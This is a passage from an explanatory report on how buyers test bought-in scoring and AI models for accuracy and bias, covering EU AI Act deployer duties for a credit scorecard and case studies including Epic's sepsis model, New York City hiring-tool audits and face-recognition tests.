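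The errors now cost €2.15 million, plus the officers' time. The old scorecard's errors would have cost about €2.14 million on the same borrowers, so the lender would give up everything it hoped to save on defaults and lost customers. The committee has to decide whether the smaller gap is worth losing those savings. It should also expect the officers to do worse on a busy day than in a trial, and compare their live decisions by group every month.

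### Separate cut-offs for each group

A cheaper way to close the gap would be to keep the cut-off at 600 for group A and lower it to 585 only for group B. The true positive rates would be 85% and 84%. But an applicant with a score of 590 would get a loan if they were in group B and be refused if they were in group A.

If the groups are men and women, or people of different ethnic origins, EU law would normally treat this as direct discrimination. A lender generally can't defend a rule that refers to the group itself by showing that it serves a legitimate aim, as it might with a neutral rule. In Test-Achats (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics. EU countries may allow measures that compensate a disadvantaged group, but in Kalanke (1995) the court rejected an automatic preference for women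 in promotions. A lender that relied on being allowed to compensate a group, without a national law that clearly covered its case, would be taking a serious risk.

The United States has a more specific ban for employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits them from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Separate cut-offs would also require the lender to know the group of every live applicant. If the groups are ethnic, Article 4a is a doubtful basis for collecting that information, since the lender must delete the labels once it has corrected the bias. If a supplier offers to fix the model by adding 15 points to every score in group B, that has the same effect as a separate cut-off. A better fix would give the model information, such as a record of rent payments, that helps it distinguish more accurately between good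 and bad borrowers in group B.

### What the AI Act requires of a deployer

A lender that decides to use the model becomes the deployer of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out a deployer's main duties, which apply from December 2027 unless the exemption for systems already on sale covers the model.

The lender must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions limit the score to loans of up to €20,000, the lender's software could block it for larger ones. If they specify a range of cut-offs, the lender has to check that its cut-off of 585 falls within it. The lender must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who has four minutes per file and needs a manager's signature to approve anyone below 585 would be unlikely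 to qualify. Article 4, which the 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union softened, separately requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee a particular level.

The deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The lender controls its application form but not the credit bureau's records, so it has to correct a form that many applicants leave incomplete.

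The lender must monitor the system according to the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in lending could be one.

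The Act doesn't specify how large a gap between groups has to be before the lender must suspend the system. The lender's own targets may help settle this, because a lender that has recorded a gap as unacceptable will struggle to argue later that it had no reason for concern. That could tempt some organisations not to measure such gaps, but they would still be liable for any discrimination and would probably learn of it when someone brought a claim.

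Deployers must keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This lender needs two years to learn whether a borrower defaulted, so six months is too short. It should keep the records it needs to match scores with outcomes and answer disputes, and justify the retention period under data protection law. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the supplier may hold the only logs, and the lender's access will depend on its contract.

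If EU financial services law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules and keeps the logs as part of the records that law requires. A bank clearly qualifies, but a lender that isn't a bank should check whether such rules apply to it. The exception for these institutions refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so the safer reading is that a bank must still suspend a dangerous system and report incidents.

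Deployers must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and must cooperate with the authorities. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. If the Act requires a system to be registered in the EU database, a public authority may not use it unless it is registered there.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

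Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess how their use of it could affect people's fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess any Annex III system, except those for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. It also requires any deployer to assess a system for credit scoring or for pricing and assessing risk in life and health insurance. The lender is therefore covered, but an ordinary private company that buys a recruitment tool isn't, even though the tool is high-risk.

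The article lists six elements, which the lender might complete like this:

| Required element | Lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Process in which the deployer will use the system | Online applications for unsecured loans of up to €20,000, with automatic approval at 585 or above and an officer's decision below |
| Period and frequency of use | Every application, about 1,000 a month, until the permission ends |
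| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, and group B in particular |
| Specific risks of harm to them | The model fails to approve 16% of good borrowers in group B and 10% in group A before review, and some people get loans they can't repay |
| Human oversight | Trained officers with authority to approve, and a monthly comparison of their decisions by group |
| Measures if the risks materialise | Send all applications to officers, inform the supplier, reopen affected refusals and handle complaints |

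In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment that it or the provider has already made. The lender should be careful with the provider's assessment, which can't describe the lender's applicants or officers. The lender must update the information if any element changes, for example if it moves the cut-off again. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Much of the new assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for high-risk uses of personal data, including automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions about people. The data protection assessment describes the processing, its necessity, the risks to individuals and the safeguards. The AI Act originally provided that the new assessment would "complement" it. The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to the relevant sections of the data protection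 assessment or copy them into the new one. The lender might reuse its description of data flows and security, and add its figures for each group and its oversight arrangements. Article 26 also requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare the data protection assessment.

On 16 November 2026, the AI Office published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, a questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An explanatory notice covers who must make the assessment and when. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems.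 Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

The lender also needs a way to rank the risks. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers EU-funded researchers a method in an advice note that is expressly not official guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a scale for such researchers with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. The scale rates each right separately, without numerical scores or averages across rights. This approach is sensible for a lender too, because good data security does not help a creditworthy applicant whom the model refuses.

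### Which duties require a fairness test

The AI Act does not require the lender, as a deployer, to test a bought-in model for fairness. The lender's duties under the Act are mostly based on the premise that someone else has already done this testing.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it require a fairness test? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system against metrics fixed in advance, and examine the data for bias (Articles 9 and 10) | Provider | Yes, but the Act sets no fairness measure or limit |
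| Record metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts (Annex IV) | Provider | It presupposes the results |
| Monitor the system (Article 26) | Deployer | Only if the instructions call for one |
| Identify specific risks to groups (Article 27) | Certain deployers | No, but it presupposes knowledge of the risks |
| Process sensitive data to find bias (Article 4a) | Provider or deployer | No, it only permits the processing |
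| Avoid direct and indirect discrimination | Everyone the equality laws cover | No, but results may be needed as a defence |

Article 27 requires the lender to take into account the information in the provider's instructions. The article does not expressly forbid the lender from completing the assessment using the provider's figures alone, but the entry on risks to group B would then describe other lenders' customers.

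Discrimination law gives the lender a stronger reason to test. Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant first has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The lender then has to prove that it did not discriminate. If a claimant shows that group B gets far fewer loans, a lender without test results by group has little evidence to defend itself.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

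A buyer can take on the provider's much heavier duties without intending to. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* describes three ways this can happen:

- The buyer puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- The buyer substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- The buyer changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

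A lender that shows customers the supplier's score under its own brand risks the first. The second requires a substantial change, which the Act defines as one that the provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Choosing a cut-off that the instructions leave open shouldn't count, but retraining the model on the lender's own loans might. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI systems change frequently and that the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies.

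The third way, changing a system's purpose, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a lender buys a general chatbot to draft emails, and a manager starts asking it to rate loan applications. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, so the lender may now be the provider of a high-risk system, even though the software hasn't changed. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment and registration, and it would have to carry out the provider's tests itself.

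Whether this happens depends partly on how the supplier describes its product. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a general-purpose system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude such uses. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote the banned use. Together with Article 25, this leads to three different results for the lender:

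| What the supplier's materials convey | Who is the provider | What the supplier owes the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The system suits almost any task, with no consistent exclusion of high-risk uses | Normally the supplier, because the system was already high-risk | Instructions for use, as for any high-risk system |
| The system is for drafting emails, with no statement about high-risk uses | The lender, once it rates loan applications | Cooperation, documentation and technical access |
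| The supplier clearly rules out turning the system into a high-risk one | The lender, if it does so anyway | No cooperation or documentation under this rule |

The guidelines are a non-binding draft, so the first row could change. The third row is in the Act itself and is the worst position for a buyer, because the buyer would have all the provider's duties but no right to the information needed to fulfil them. Before anyone uses a general language model to assess people, the lender should read the usage policy and get the supplier's written agreement to that use.

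Where the supplier does owe cooperation, the original Act required it to give the "reasonably expected technical access". The 2026 amendment adds that, where relevant, the first provider must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The same duties apply when a buyer becomes the provider by rebranding or substantially modifying a system. The amendment doesn't define "targeted", and it protects trade secrets. A lender could reasonably argue that the access includes a fixed version of the model and enough queries for the tests it must now perform, but a supplier may resist giving access to the model's internals.

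A lender that builds its own credit tool on a language model is the provider from the start. The Act requires the lender and the model's supplier to set out in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the lender needs to comply. This rule exempts tools and components under open-source licences, but not general-purpose models. Separate rules require most developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

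### The test report

The lender's own test report supplies the figures for the impact assessment and for any later dispute. Another analyst should be able to repeat the test from it, and a committee member should be able to find the decision on the first page. For this lender, it might contain the following, with true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN) for each group:

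| Part | Lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Limited use until 31 March 2028, with automatic approval at 585 or above, officers deciding all other applications, and no automatic refusals |
| Who decided | Credit committee, 15 March 2027, with any dissent recorded |
| Model | Version 3 of the supplier's credit score, queried through the production service in January 2027 |
| Use tested | Online applications for unsecured loans of up to €20,000 |
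| Targets | Accuracy of at least 80%, impact ratio of at least 0.80, and a gap in true positive rates of at most 5 points, all fixed before the first query and unchanged since |
| Test set | 4,000 borrowers with loans from 2023 and 2024, where default means 60 days of missed payments within two years |
| Groups | 3,000 people in A and 1,000 in B, according to identity documents |
| Counts at 600 | A: 2,040 TP, 360 FN, 180 FP, 420 TN. B: 525 TP, 175 FN, 75 FP, 225 TN |
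| Counts at 585 | A: 2,160 TP, 240 FN, 240 FP, 360 TN. B: 588 TP, 112 FN, 105 FP, 195 TN |
| Counts at 585 with officers' review | A: 2,280 TP, 120 FN, 270 FP, 330 TN. B: 644 TP, 56 FN, 125 FP, 175 TN |
| Verdicts with review | Accuracy 85.7% (84.6 to 86.8), met. Impact ratio 0.90 (0.87 to 0.94), met. Gap 3 points (0.8 to 5.2), undecided |
| Paired test | In 500 pairs, "Ms" lowered the approval rate by 3.2 points (0.7 to 5.7) |
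| Cost of errors | €2.15 million with review, €1.81 million at 600, and €2.14 million for the old scorecard |
| Known limits | The lender chose 585 on the same borrowers, and nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. With plausible assumptions about them, group B's true positive rate at 600 would be 61% to 71% instead of 75% |
| Conditions | Remove titles and repeat the tests before launch, test again on loans from 2025, and compare officers' decisions by group every month |
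| Files | Scores, outcomes, code, logs, the officers' trial decisions and the supplier's written answers, each with its location and deletion date |

The paired test leads to a condition even though the lender set no target for it. If the title itself makes the model refuse women, that is probably direct discrimination, which the lender could not excuse by setting a tolerance. The lender can stop sending titles, but first names also indicate sex, so it has to repeat the paired test with the first names changed. It also has to score the 4,000 borrowers again, because removing a field can change everyone's score.

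The report includes the counts for both the cut-off the committee rejected and the one it accepted. A regulator or court can then calculate measures the lender didn't choose and see what the lender gave up to get the smaller gap. If the report gave only the counts for the accepted cut-off, readers wouldn't know that the lender had tried another one first, and they would trust the result too much.

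## What tests of bought-in models have found

Lenders have little reason to publish their test reports, so most public evidence about bought-in models comes from other fields. University hospitals in the United States have published some of the most detailed results, because they hold their own patients' records and employ researchers. New York City has required employers to post audits of hiring tools since 2023. Academics and government laboratories have tested commercial face-analysis software.

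### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of patient-record software to US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

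Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

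The published figures for an alert threshold of 6 imply these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it flagged correctly. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients the model flagged.

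Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for predicting what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

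Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital must tune the threshold for its own staff. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Jercich quotes the reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* and notes that a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range.

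Epic's point about tuning is fair for false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Raising the threshold would have meant fewer alerts, but it could not have reduced the 1,709 missed cases.

Doctors and nurses had not noticed how poorly the model performed because they see alerts one patient at a time, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. A nurse who gets seven false alarms and one correct alert can't tell how many cases the model never flagged. Similarly, a loan officer can't tell how many refused applicants would have repaid.

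Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the same model from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The lowest figure comes from a study that counted only scores from before treatment began. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the studies' results came from differences between hospitals or methods rather than chance, so a hospital could not assume the average applied to its own patients.

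### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. The new version did better than the old one at all four.

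| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time Epic's own AUCs, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the local results. But none of these hospitals could have used a supplier's AUC to decide where to set the threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the test, possibly far fewer.

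The last row of the table shows a fault that the AUC does not reflect. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without one. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means advance warning for only about 42% of all cases. That last figure depends on how quickly a hospital takes blood and gets results, which no supplier can know in advance.

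Alerts also remained a burden, because staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

Because the four health systems were already using the new version, its alerts might have influenced the outcomes in the test. If an alert prompts a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

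Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, avoided the problem by testing the new version silently before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored patients and stored the results, but clinicians did not see them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) analysed 198,494 visits. The AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 on two other official definitions. A lender could likewise run a new credit model silently beside its old scorecard.

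Even the AUC of 0.89 made the model look better than it was, because 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home. Few of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A credit model's AUC can be inflated in the same way if the supplier's test includes many applicants whom any lender would refuse.

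Both studies also compared performance across patient groups. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Groups with similar AUCs can still have different error rates, so a hospital also has to count missed cases and false alarms by group at the threshold it uses.

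Some healthcare organisations kept using the first version after the poor results. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version.

### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to measure how many checked their models on their own patients. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

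The rates have since risen. The US government's health technology office, ONC, analysed the 2024 survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Among hospitals that used predictive models, 71% had checked all or most of them for accuracy and 57% for bias. Including hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models raises the figures to 82% and 74%. The survey did not cover the quality or results of the checks, and usually one senior technology manager answered for the whole hospital.

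The averages conceal large differences between hospitals:

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Checked all or most models for accuracy | Checked all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Uses the leading supplier of patient records | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% |

Money and expertise explain much of this. In Nong's study, hospitals with higher profit margins tested more often, and so did those that built their own models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers reasoned that building a model and testing one take similar skills. So the hospitals that rely most on suppliers' claims are often the least able to check them. They may also have the greatest need to check, because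 suppliers often design models for patients very different from those of a small rural hospital, according to Nong.

Hospitals were also less likely to test models used for billing or follow-up care than models that predict risks to inpatients. The researchers suggest that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative uses as low-risk. Yet the biased algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was used to allocate extra care.

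Hospitals are now buying more systems that write text, and these are harder to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that 85% of these got at least some of it from companies other than their patient-records supplier. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certificate for responsible use of AI that covers bias and monitoring. The certificate is voluntary, according to HIT Consultant (2026), so hospitals that already test are probably the most likely to apply.

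### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that make buyers publish fairness results. Employers must have their hiring tools independently audited every year and post a summary of the impact ratios. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

Soon afterwards, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. In *New Research*, Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, reported that of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted the notice telling applicants about the tool.

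These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city defines this narrowly: the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or override other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one of three equally important factors is exempt, and outsiders can't easily check whether managers weigh it that way.

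The audits that employers post are probably not typical. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that 96% of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. But Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with worse results withheld them, since a published audit could help an applicant sue. A lawyer might reasonably advise that ignoring the law is less risky than posting evidence of discrimination.

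Gerchick and colleagues then spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They found that missing data could change many of the results. For example, suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. It also selects 60 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If that group consisted of 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selected 50 of the men and 10 of the women, the true ratio would be 0.71.

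The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department depended largely on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors tested the city's helpline with 12 calls, staff sent only three to the right place (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so few could have complained.

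The December 2025 audit made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (January 2026), the law firm DLA Piper warned employers to expect stricter enforcement, but this forecast is not evidence that fines had followed. The city's supervision of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

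### Audits that pool several employers

Many employers buy the same hiring tool, and the city's rules allow an audit to combine their data. An employer may rely on such an audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This helps small employers, whose own applicants may be too few for a useful estimate, but the pooled figure can be badly wrong for any one of them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
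|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 (50%) | 510 of 1,100 (46%) | 0.93 |

The small employer could post a ratio of 0.93 even though the tool selects women at its own company much less often than men. Perhaps the employer uses a higher cut-off or recruits for a different kind of job.

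Pooling employers' results can also create a gap between men's and women's selection rates that no single employer has. Suppose one employer gets applications from 900 men and 100 women and selects 60% of each group, while another gets applications from 100 men and 900 women and selects 20% of each. Together they select 56% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.43.

The auditor has other choices that affect the result. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law allows audits to leave out some past data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses the omission. It also lets auditors decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for its own rows of the pooled data, the number of people with no recorded group, and the range of results across customers. If one customer in five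 has a ratio below 0.8, a pooled ratio of 0.93 gives a new buyer little assurance about its own results.

### Commercial face analysis

The best-known black-box audit that led suppliers to change their products is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

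Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, adding two companies, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Supplier | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

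All three companies named in the first audit released better versions within months, while the two companies added in the re-test had error rates close to those found in the first audit. This suggests that public naming contributed to the improvements, although five companies are too few to prove it. The re-test used the same photographs as the first audit, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other photographs.

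In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published face recognition results by demographic group for 189 algorithms, tested on more than 18 million photographs. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The differences varied greatly between algorithms and were much smaller for some of the most accurate ones. A buyer therefore has to look up the results for the exact algorithm and version it is considering.

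### Tests for public bodies in Britain and Singapore

British police forces have commissioned tests of face recognition from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In 2023 it tested the live system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use to look for wanted people in crowds. At the recommended threshold it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but false matches were so rare that the test could not have detected a moderate difference. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly flagged Black people more often than people from other ethnic groups.

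A later test by the same laboratory, which the Home Office published in December 2025, found a much larger problem in software that searches the national police database. At one of the settings tested, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so comparing only ethnic groups would not have shown that Black women were the most affected.

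That month, the Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the leaders reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads. The police had the evidence and the power to act on it, but had not agreed beforehand how many leads they would give up to reduce the bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm.

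In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations seldom had suitable test data ready, so the testers often had to create it. Participants also found that checking only the final answer could miss errors in earlier steps, such as retrieving the wrong document. An organisation that builds a tool on a bought-in language model can check those steps itself, even though it can't see inside the model. Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

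### Who had the data and who could act

| Test | Who supplied the data | Who ran or commissioned it | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | The hospitals | The hospitals' own researchers | The hospitals, by changing the threshold or switching the model off, and Epic |
| Local Law 144 audits | Employers and suppliers | Employers or suppliers, through an auditor | Employers, suppliers and the city |
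| *Gender Shades* | The researchers | Academics | The suppliers |
| Police database search | The testing laboratory and the police | The Home Office | The police and the Home Office |

Outsiders could find the faults in face analysis because anyone can collect photographs and judge whether the model's answers are right. Nobody outside a hospital could have found that 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases began before the model had a usable score, or that Michigan needed a threshold less than half of Emory's. A credit model is more like the sepsis model, because only lenders and credit bureaus know who repaid.

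The organisations paying for the tests also faced different risks from a bad result. Michigan's researchers worked for the buyer and could publish a bad result about a supplier. An employer in New York pays for an audit that might be used against it in court, and it also decides whether the law applies to it. Publishing every audit in a central register, as Wright and colleagues recommend, would make missing audits easier to spot, but employers would still decide whether they had to submit one.

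Small buyers could copy how the four health systems tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Each ran the same analysis on its own patients, with the same definition of sepsis, and shared its results but no patient records. The published tables show each system's results separately. A group of small lenders could test a shared credit model in the same way, splitting the cost of designing the test while each still learned how the model treated its own applicants.
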